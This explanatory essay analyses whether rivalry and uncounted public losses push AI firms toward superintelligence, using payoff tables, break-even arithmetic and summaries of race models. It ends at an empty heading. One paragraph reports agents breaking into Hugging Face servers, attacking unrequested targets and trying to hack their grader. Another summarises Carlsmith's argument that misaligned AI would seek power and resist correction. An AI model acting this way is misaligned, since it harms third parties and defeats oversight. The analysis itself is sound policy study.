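# Do competitive incentives push AI firms toward superintelligence when the public bears the cost of misalignment?

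## What the question means and the ideas it uses

A company that builds more capable AI systems keeps much of the profit they bring. If one of those systems caused a catastrophe, most of the loss would fall on people with no stake in the company. Economists and AI researchers have asked whether this gap, together with competition, pushes companies toward superintelligence faster than is good for the public, and perhaps for the companies themselves.

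The people who run these companies are unusually frank about the danger. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) collects these statements and similar ones. Yet development has sped up. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In September 2026, several heads of rival firms joined him in calling for a slower pace, though none of them proposed stopping.

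The executives' behavior can be explained without bad faith, although it could also mean that they do not believe their own warnings. Elon Musk of xAI, for example, has indicated that he takes part because he expects others to build superintelligence with or without him, according to Scher and colleagues. A firm in that position can sincerely want all firms to slow down and still gain by speeding up its own work.

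### The firms and what they are building

A frontier firm is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin counts Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as the top four in the United States. Meta also trains large models. Chinese developers are not far behind. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's most advanced work halted. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats that year as the longest the leader can delay without losing its lead.

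Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. They also work as agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, sometimes in large groups. As of December 2026, no firm has built a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human performance across almost all economically relevant tasks. Semafor reported in January 2026 that Amodei expects systems "better than humans at essentially everything" soon.

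Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. It has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the safeguards (ABC7 Los Angeles, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, 2026).

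In this debate, catastrophe means very large and irreversible harm from misaligned AI, up to permanent loss of human control or extinction. It excludes job losses and terrorists' use of AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the usual reason for thinking that misalignment could cause such harm. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a system that plans well and has the wrong goals would tend to acquire power and work against people trying to correct it, which a hazard like nuclear contamination does not do.

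### Whose loss a firm leaves out

Suppose a factory dumps dye into a river. The owner saves $1 million by not buying a filter, and a fishing village downstream loses $5 million worth of fish. The owner doesn't bear that loss, so the dumping continues, even though the filter would cost less than the lost fish are worth. Economists call the village's loss an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides.

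Products can also harm people who didn't buy them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) gives the example of a recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with suspect brakes. A driver who learns of the fault can refuse to buy the car, which gives the manufacturer a reason to fix it. A pedestrian can't apply that pressure, and most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm are in the same position.

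AI differs from the river example in two ways. First, the executives making the decisions are also exposed to the harm. Carlsmith compares reckless deployment of AI to carbon emissions but points out that the harm to the people deciding could be severe and, in some cases, immediate. That should make them careful, although one decision may add only a little to the total risk, and small risks from many firms add up. Second, AI brings large benefits to outsiders as well as dangers. A firm that sells a cure does not collect everything the cure is worth to patients, so where benefits are concerned, it may have too little reason to hurry.

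The part of the expected catastrophe loss that a firm leaves out of its own calculation is its uncounted harm. Some of it falls on rival firms and some on the public, and the proportions matter. Take two firms, each worth $30 billion, and a catastrophe that would destroy both and cost the public $10,000 billion. (The numbers are invented, and the last is far too low for extinction.) One firm speeds up and adds one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. The expected losses are then:

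| Who bears it | Expected loss | Does the firm count it? |
|---|---|---|
| The firm itself | $0.3 billion | Yes |
| Its rival | $0.3 billion | No |
| The public | $100 billion | No |

The firm counts $0.3 billion out of $100.6 billion. If the two firms made the decision jointly, they would count $0.6 billion, still less than 1% of the total. To account for the remaining $100 billion, someone outside the industry has to charge the firms for it or limit what they may do.

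The loss to rivals and the loss to the public are different, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Economic models of the race often contain only the loss to rivals. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each of three competing labs counts one third of the danger that its own speed adds, because the other two thirds would fall on its competitors. Gan compares their race with a common rule, meaning one limit on speed or risk that binds every firm at once. The rule in the model is the one that is best for the labs together, and Gan states that the model excludes losses outside the labs. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) likewise assumes that a disaster matters to firms only because it ends their profits, and adds that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account. So a finding from such models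 that firms would slow down, or would agree to, reflects only the firms' interests, and the public could want them to go slower still.

The interests of firms and the public can even be opposed. A price war hurts every seller and helps buyers, which is why antitrust law forbids sellers to end it by agreement. A common rule for AI firms carries a related danger called regulatory capture, in which the rule ends up serving the firms it should restrain, for instance by keeping new competitors out.

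### Racing, pacing and equilibrium

Racing means developing capabilities as fast as possible, regardless of the state of safety work. Pacing means slowing capability development, but not stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. The incentive to race is the prize, the extra profit or position a firm gains by reaching a capability before its rivals.

A small example shows how the prize and the danger interact. Two firms, A and B, each choose to race or to pace. If both pace, each ends up with a business worth $30 billion and nothing goes wrong. If only one races, it takes most of the market and is worth $50 billion, while the other is left with $10 billion. If both race, neither gets ahead and each is worth $30 billion again. Any racing, by one firm or both, brings a chance of a catastrophe that wipes out both firms. (Fudenberg and Koh make a similar assumption: in their model the danger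 depends on the more advanced firm.)

Suppose that chance is 20 percent. A lone racer can then expect 80 percent of $50 billion, or $40 billion. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| Catastrophe chance 20% ($ billion) | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 30, B 30 | A 8, B 40 |
| **A races** | A 40, B 8 | A 24, B 24 |

A does better by racing whether B paces (40 rather than 30) or races (24 rather than 8). The same holds for B, so both race and get 24 each, although both would get 30 if they both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms racing is the only equilibrium in this table, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. Neither firm would keep a promise to pace, because each would gain by breaking it.

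Now raise the chance of catastrophe to 50 percent and change nothing else.

| Catastrophe chance 50% ($ billion) | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | A 30, B 30 | A 5, B 25 |
| **A races** | A 25, B 5 | A 15, B 15 |

If B paces, A now prefers to pace as well (30 against 25). If B races, A still prefers to race (15 against 5). This is a trust game with two equilibria, one where both firms pace and one where both race, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these payoffs, A should pace only if it thinks the probability that B will pace is above two thirds. At an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, that threshold falls to one in six. In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing however confident it is that B will pace.

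In a trust game, letting firms see what their rivals are doing may be enough to prevent a race, but a prisoner's dilemma played once needs penalties or some other change to the payoffs. People disagree about which game fits AI. Martin thinks the American firms see their position as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments racing to superintelligence are in a trust game, because a race could end in war or loss of control and each side would rather hold back if the other did. Both could be right, since firms and governments have different things to lose. The size of the prize also affects which game applies. In the example, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game at a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, but if a lone racer were worth only $35 billion and its rival $25 billion, the change would come at about 14 percent.

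Suppose instead that when both firms race, they sell better products sooner and each is worth $40 billion rather than $30 billion. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, each can expect $32 billion, which is more than the $30 billion from pacing. Both firms would then race even if they could sign a binding contract not to, and the public would bear an expected loss of $2,000 billion. Game theorists call this payoff order Deadlock. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from a game with this order in each round, and mutual safety becomes the better joint outcome only when the risk that unsafe players accumulate can exceed about 13 percent. The AI race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only if the firms would be better off if all of them slowed down.

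One-shot tables also leave out the fact that real firms interact repeatedly. If one firm speeds up, its rivals can respond by speeding up too, which makes cooperation easier than the tables suggest. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* warns that one-shot games tend to be too pessimistic for this reason.

### Measuring the danger over time

The tables treat catastrophe as a single throw of the dice. Models of the race usually spread the danger over months and measure it as a hazard: the rate per unit of time at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it has not yet occurred. Gan gives the arithmetic. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, and the chance of catastrophe within the year is

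1 − e^(−0.12) ≈ 0.11, or about 11 percent.

If the hazard is 1 percent a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is slightly below 12 percent, because the catastrophe can happen only once. Over five years, the same monthly hazard gives a chance of about 45 percent.

The AI Futures Project also uses one percent a month as the example figure in its proposal to cap the risk that each frontier company may create. Three companies at the limit would together create a 3 percent risk each month, or about 30 percent over a year.

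Slower development does not necessarily lower the total risk. Gan separates two kinds of risk. One comes from having a model in use and builds up with every month it runs. The other comes with each step forward, when developers train a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it reduces the total risk only if researchers use the extra time to learn something that makes later models safer.

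### Four views

People who accept all of these definitions still reach different answers. One view, which draws on Carlsmith's argument about externalities, is that firms take too much risk because most of the loss would fall on the public. Another, closer to Gan's, is that rivalry makes firms race for the prize even when a catastrophe would ruin them too. Fudenberg and Koh support the more hopeful view that, when the shared danger is great enough, firms that care only about their own profits can restrain themselves without government intervention. Opponents of a slowdown hold that delay harms the public more than speed does, because it postpones cures and economic growth.

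## The view that firms take too much risk because the public bears the loss

Releasing a new system can be a good bet for an AI developer that ignores most of the possible loss, even if it is a terrible bet for everyone else. Carlsmith adds that a partly selfish developer may accept far more risk than society would, and that future generations would accept even less than society.

Firms lose money over many safety failures. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that kills cats, and Carlsmith notes that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. AI firms therefore have good commercial reasons to fix the faults their customers notice. Carlsmith worries more about a system that behaves well enough to sell, and earns money until it seeks power in a situation that its tests did not cover. And while Boeing survived to pay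 for its mistake, a company whose product ended human control of the world would probably never have to.

Other ways of correcting an externality also work badly here. The fishing village downstream from the dye factory could bargain with the owner, because few people are involved, they can all see the dead fish, and a court would enforce the deal. An AI company would have to bargain with billions of people who disagree about whether the danger exists. Customers won't apply much pressure either, because one subscription adds almost nothing to the risk and the most capable product is usually the most useful. If an engineer resigns in protest, the company will probably hire a replacement. Governments have often cleaned up local pollution, but AI is harder to regulate because the danger crosses borders and a politician who slows AI down would suffer politically long before voters could see a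 benefit.

The profit motive is unusually strong. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that private investors now fund most AI research and development. They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion in today's money. That is so much more than investors have spent to date that they have room to spend far more.

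### A break-even example

The following numbers are illustrative. A firm gains $1 trillion if its new system works. If the system causes a catastrophe, the firm loses its entire value, also $1 trillion, and its shareholders can't lose more than that. For a gain G, a loss L and a chance of catastrophe p, the firm breaks even when

(1 − p) × G = p × L, which gives p = G / (G + L).

If G and L are both $1 trillion, the firm breaks even at a 50 percent chance of failure. Society gains more from success, say $20 trillion, because customers and patients benefit too. But it also loses far more from failure. If the catastrophe kills 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss is $3,400 trillion.

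| | Gain if the system works | Loss if it fails | Break-even chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | 50% |
| Society | $20 trillion | $3,400 trillion | 0.6% |

If the chance of misalignment is between 0.6 and 50 percent, the firm should expect to profit from the release even though society should expect to lose. At 10 percent, for example, the firm's expected gain is $0.8 trillion and society's expected loss is $322 trillion.

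The firm's threshold depends only on the ratio of its gain to its loss, so a firm ten times as large with ten times the prize would also break even at 50 percent. Society's threshold is much more sensitive to the inputs:

| Change to the example | Society's break-even chance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Each life counts as $5 million | 1.2% |
| Society gains $200 trillion | 5.6% |
| The catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people | 0.02% |
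| Society gains $10,000 trillion | 75% |
| Society gains $10,000 trillion, and the catastrophe kills all 8.2 billion people | 11% |

With Russell's figure of $10,000 trillion for the worldwide gain from AI, society should tolerate more risk than the firm if only American lives count. But that comparison sets a worldwide gain against a national loss, and counting everyone's lives lowers the risk society should tolerate to 11 percent. The gap between firm and public therefore depends on the benefits of AI being small relative to the value of the lives at stake, which people who oppose a slowdown deny.

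The $10 million figure is close to the value per life that US agencies routinely use when they set safety policy, according to Jones (2025) in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* It reflects what people will pay to avoid small dangers: someone who would give up $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of death values their life at $10 million in this sense. Multiplying that figure by a whole population is a large extrapolation. People may well regard the death of everyone as worse than the same number of separate deaths, and the total leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

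Some philosophers would also count those future people, which makes almost any risk of extinction unacceptable. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, object that this reasoning requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today, so a democratic government can't base its policy on it. They also think the reasoning is unnecessary, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

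Other economists doubt that the loss would be total. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2026) argues that even a misaligned superintelligence might keep people alive and productive because it could take more from them over time. In Thompson's model, the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system or switch to a rival, and the system cares only about the short term. This is a useful correction to the idea that misalignment must mean extinction, but it assumes that people still produce something the system wants. A system that outperforms humans at almost every task might have little use for them. Many people would regard permanent rule by a machine as a catastrophe even if everyone survived. If such rule were half as bad as death, society's threshold in the example would be 1.2 percent.

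### What the companies stand to gain

The two leading independent AI companies in the United States are now both worth more than the firm in the example. OpenAI was raising $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026). Anthropic went public on November 19 in the largest IPO ever and ended the day with a market value of about $1.75 trillion (ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026)). Two weeks later, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put its market value at nearly $2.2 trillion. Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) gave $1.57 trillion for the same day, apparently because it used a smaller share count.

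Revenue is much smaller but has grown very fast. Anthropic took in nearly $4.6 billion in all of 2025, twelve times as much as the year before, and then $11.5 billion in a single quarter (PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition*, 2026). In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17 billion, against $10 billion for OpenAI (EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). OpenAI's growth seems to have stalled since then. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections (EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026).

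At these prices, investors are paying about 25 times annual revenue for OpenAI and more than 30 times for Anthropic, so most of each company's value rests on growth that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic has encouraged such hopes. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions the company's claim to a total addressable market of $30 trillion, the revenue available if every possible customer bought. That is roughly what the US economy produces in a year. The figure is a sales pitch to investors rather than a forecast, but it indicates the size of the prize that the company describes to them.

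A firm that depends on future growth has a higher break-even chance of catastrophe. The firm in the example was worth $1 trillion if it held the new system back. If investors instead reacted to the delay by cutting its value to $0.5 trillion, a successful release would still make it worth $2 trillion, and a catastrophe would still leave it with nothing. The firm would then do better by releasing the system unless the chance of catastrophe exceeded 75 percent.

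By contrast, shareholders of OpenAI and Anthropic could together lose at most about $3.5 trillion, a thousandth of the public loss in the example.

### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

Most published estimates lie between the two break-even points. Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent in 2021 and raised it to more than 10 percent a year later. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander 2026) describes a later survey, from 2024, of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half of the researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent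 and severe loss of human power.

Some well-known individuals give much higher estimates. Alexander reports a range of 10 to 50 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award and left Google in 2023 to warn about the dangers. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, has given even odds of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, says about 80 percent. If the risk were that high, the release in the example would be a bad bet even for the shareholders. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and now runs an AI company worth $3 billion, says he isn't worried.

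Few heads of frontier firms have given a numerical estimate of the risk. Altman warned about superintelligence without giving a probability. Amodei gave a range of 10 to 25 percent, which falls entirely within the gap, so a firm with the payoffs in the example could accept his estimate and still expect to profit.

None of these numbers is strong evidence alone, because there is no track record to check them against and the survey answers shift with the wording. The numbers also describe the danger from AI as a whole, over decades or with no time limit, while a firm decides about one system at a time. This mismatch matters less, because the break-even calculation can be divided among releases. If society's $20 trillion gain came from a thousand equal releases, each would be worth $20 billion, and society should accept about six chances in a million of catastrophe from each. If the total danger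 is 5 percent or more, the average release would exceed this limit many times over.

### How much it would be worth spending on safety

Jones takes it as given that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should spend to make it less dangerous. Jones starts with the COVID-19 pandemic, which carried a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP to limit that risk. Jones acknowledges that this response wasn't necessarily the right size, but it suggests that people will pay heavily to avoid a danger smaller than the one many experts attribute to AI. To someone who values their life at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than GDP per person.

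In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and spending on safety. A catastrophe may strike once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and more spending makes it less likely. The person should keep moving money into safety until the last dollar is worth as much there, in expected years of life, as it would be if spent on consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this happens when

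s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. The average American consumes about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth around 180 years of consumption. With a risk of 1 percent and a cautious 0.01 for η, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

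In the full model, the first dollars spent reduce risk more than later ones. In its main version, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Jones gives no weight to future generations here. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent of GDP.

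Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, letting the initial risk vary between 0 and 2 percent. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65 percent of the runs, but zero in 33 percent, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10 percent, which fits the surveys better, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 13 percent.

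The model's weakest input is how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe, which no one has measured. If spending were only a fifth as effective as in the main version, the optimal amount in the model would be zero. The results make a good case for spending more if useful work is available, but they can't establish whether there is any.

They also suggest that the public's interest in safety may far exceed what companies could do alone. The low-end amount, one percent of US GDP, is about $290 billion a year. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, so they couldn't fund it even by spending all their revenue on safety. Jones's typical person bears the whole loss, whereas no company does. Jones calls the externalities of the AI labs "huge", thinks the outcome is almost certainly wasteful without intervention,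 and raises the idea of taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

### The people who decide would die too

Critics of the market-failure argument conclude that extinction isn't really an external cost, because an AI that killed everyone would also kill the executives who released it. They argue that a selfish but well-informed executive already has every reason to be careful, and that the problem is that nobody can predict what these systems will do. If they are right, better forecasts would help more than a tax.

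This objection is stronger than it first appears, because rich people have little to gain from more money. Jones's model can be used to put numbers on this, although Jones doesn't do so. It assumes that each extra dollar adds less to a person's well-being than the one before, up to a limit. If an average American has 40 years left, worth 180 years of consumption in total, well-being per year (ignoring discounting) is

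u = 5.5 − 1/c,

where c is consumption as a multiple of the average. The average person is at 4.5, and no amount of money can lift anyone above 5.5. That person would accept at most an 18 percent risk of death in return for unlimited wealth (1 − 4.5/5.5). Someone who already consumes a hundred times the average is at 5.49 and would accept at most about 0.2 percent. An executive with these preferences who thought that a single release had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would have to be badly confused to go ahead for the money.

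Executives rarely face a choice like that, however, because the danger builds up over many releases. Suppose one release adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. On the figures used earlier, the expected loss is $340 billion for the public and $1,000 for a person whose life is valued at $10 million. Even the very rich executive in the previous paragraph would accept such a risk for a 6 percent rise in consumption. A thousand such releases across the industry would add up to an almost 10 percent chance of catastrophe, yet fear for their own lives would never have given the people in charge a strong reason to stop. The objection is therefore much weaker against a long series of small gambles than against a single reckless one.

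People also risk their lives for things other than money. Carlsmith lists power, glory, national strength, a social cause, ideology and scientific discovery, and is not reassured by the thought that a decision-maker would knowingly be risking death. A founder who hopes that AI will cure diseases may accept a serious personal risk with a clear conscience. Jones found in earlier work that fairly large risks can be rational if AI would also lengthen people's lives. But the founder would be accepting the risk on behalf of billions of people who have not agreed to it.

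Developers may also underestimate the danger. Bengio and colleagues suggest that they are prone to motivated reasoning, the tendency to believe what suits one's finances, ambitions or self-image. Someone who earns a fortune by building AI has reasons to conclude that the danger is small, and would then feel no conflict between profit and survival.

The evidence that money makes AI company leaders complacent about risk is mixed. Alexander notes that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. If money simply made people complacent, company leaders should sound calmer than academics. Money could still bias leaders' beliefs about their own firm, such as the belief that it is more careful than its rivals and should stay ahead. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is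 genuine but thinks it "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

Companies also lose some of the people who worry most about the risk. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions, because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". These departures show that some employees will give up a lot of money to avoid taking part, but they also leave the decisions to colleagues who find the risk easier to accept.

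Better evidence of the danger should slow down leaders who underestimate it, but those who judge it correctly and go ahead because others would bear most of the loss will not change course until someone changes their incentives. Amodei continues to build more capable systems despite his own estimate of the danger, so a failure to notice it can't be the whole explanation in his case.

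## The view that rivalry drives the race even when firms share the loss

Amodei himself points to competition. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement." In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that both companies want a slower race but neither wants to slow down alone.

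On this view, firms race even though their executives know that a catastrophe would ruin the firms too. Several models show how this can happen. These models leave out the public, so the danger in them remains even after every firm has taken its own ruin into account.

### Cutting safety to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability c, somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability s and causes a catastrophe with probability 1 − s. The payoffs are:

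| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| It wins and its AI works | 1 |
| A rival wins and the rival's AI works | 1 − e |
| The winner's AI causes a catastrophe | 0 |

The letter e stands for enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe. A firm's enmity would be close to 1 if a rival's success would put it out of business.

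Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that all teams choose the same s. Each then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of catastrophe for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

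s × e / μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ / (e × n).

The chance of catastrophe is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. It rises with the number of teams, n, and with the enmity between them, e. It falls as μ grows, because μ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. When μ is close to 0, almost any cut in safety is enough to win, and the teams abandon safety completely.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when each team knows its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of catastrophe:

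| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to compensate, while a team that knows nothing has no such reason. When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but the smaller its lead, the less safely it does so. If it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1, a rival could overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 lower. Since safety can't fall below 0, the leader can choose a level of at most 0.3 and still be sure of winning, which means a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader with a lead of 1 could be completely safe.

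This finding is only limited evidence against proposals to make AI companies more open with each other, because the teams learn about each other's capabilities but not each other's precautions. They also choose only once, so even if a team could see a rival's precautions, it couldn't respond by being careful too. In the trust game described earlier, being able to see a rival's caution made restraint possible.

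Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the chance of catastrophe is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

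The model's weakest assumption is that each firm chooses its level of safety only once, since real firms can respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh call the model static for this reason, and they get less pessimistic results when firms can quickly see that a rival has stopped. The model also makes the doubtful assumption that even the smallest lead decides who wins. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* drops this assumption and gives each of two players some probability of deploying first, depending on what both spend on capabilities. A tiny cut in safety then improves a player's odds only slightly, so the player has less reason to keep undercutting its rival.

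### Dividing resources between speed and safety

A firm that assigns its best researchers to building the next model can't also assign them to making it safe. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this trade-off. Firms compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

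If the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms together spend more on speed, and AGI is more likely to cause a catastrophe when it comes. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they expect to lose from AGI rather than gain, but they still race.

A small game with the same ingredients helps to explain this. It is simpler than the model in the paper, and its numbers are invented. Each firm spends some share of its resources on speed and the rest on safety, and the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe equals the share it spent on speed. The first firm to reach AGI gains $1 trillion if the system works, and its rivals get nothing. A catastrophe costs every firm $1 trillion. If the whole industry spent everything on speed, AGI would take 20 months on average, and if it spent half, AGI would take twice as long. Firms discount future money at 6 percent a year. In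 equilibrium:

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Average time to AGI | Expected payoff to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 11.5 years | +$420 billion |
| 2 | 22% | 7.5 years | +$116 billion |
| 3 | 25% | 6.7 years | 0 |
| 5 | 27% | 6.1 years | −$94 billion |
| 10 | 29% | 5.7 years | −$164 billion |

A firm without rivals can take its time, because nobody else will build superintelligence while it works on safety. Once it has rivals, each month of caution gives one of them a chance to finish first, and the rival's system might also cause a catastrophe. These risks make staying in the race worth less to the firm, so it has less to lose by hurrying.

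With more than three firms in the race, each expects to lose money. Each of five firms expects to lose $94 billion, and all five would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that quit while the other four carried on as before would expect to lose $188 billion, because it would give up its chance at the prize and still face most of the danger. Dziuda gave the same explanation to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), saying that a catastrophe hits firms whether or not they are in the market, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

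The critical number of firms in this game is 2 plus the ratio of the prize to a firm's own loss. If the prize were five times the loss, racing would be a losing proposition for all the firms only if there were more than seven of them.

Gan measures the effect of competition separately from the effect of firms ignoring everyone else's losses. Even a firm with no rivals accepts a 14 percent chance of catastrophe, because its payoffs leave out those losses. Removing competition would therefore reduce the danger but still leave the industry unsafe.

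### When more resources make the race safer

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more money and computing power always brings AGI sooner. Whether it raises or lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

The small game behaves in the same way. When every firm's resources double, the share each firm spends on speed falls from 22.1 to 21.4 percent in a race between two firms, stays at 25 percent with three, and rises from 27.3 to 27.8 percent with five. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer, so its outcome matters more to the firms today. In a two-firm race, each firm expects a good outcome and now has more reason to protect it. In a five-firm race, each expects a bad outcome whatever it does, so it focuses mainly on improving its chance of winning.

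These changes are small, but they could matter for policy. Limits on computing power, a common proposal for slowing AI down, might lower the chance of catastrophe in a crowded industry and raise it in one with two firms. Dziuda suggests combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. It would be hard to persuade the public to accept this, since it means subsidizing a few very rich companies. The result also covers only the chance of catastrophe when AGI arrives, so it leaves out the harm that faster arrival would do if society needs time to prepare.

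Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm can sometimes gain by committing to a slower, safer course. If the commitment is credible, its rivals slow down too, because they have less to fear from a careful competitor. In the two-firm game, if one firm commits to spending 18 percent on speed instead of 22.1, the other goes down to 21.2 percent. The firm that made the commitment gains about $3 billion and its rival gains about $36 billion, so a firm has little incentive to go first. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could also lead private firms to slow down, and it wouldn't need to make a profit.

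The model's most questionable assumption is the sharp division between speed and safety. Some safety work makes products more reliable and easier to sell, as with the cleaning robot, and some requires the most capable AI models. Where the same work serves both purposes, competition can increase funding for safety as well as reduce it. The model fits better where safety brings in no revenue, such as long tests for rare failures that no customer has seen.

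### Whether more rivals make things worse

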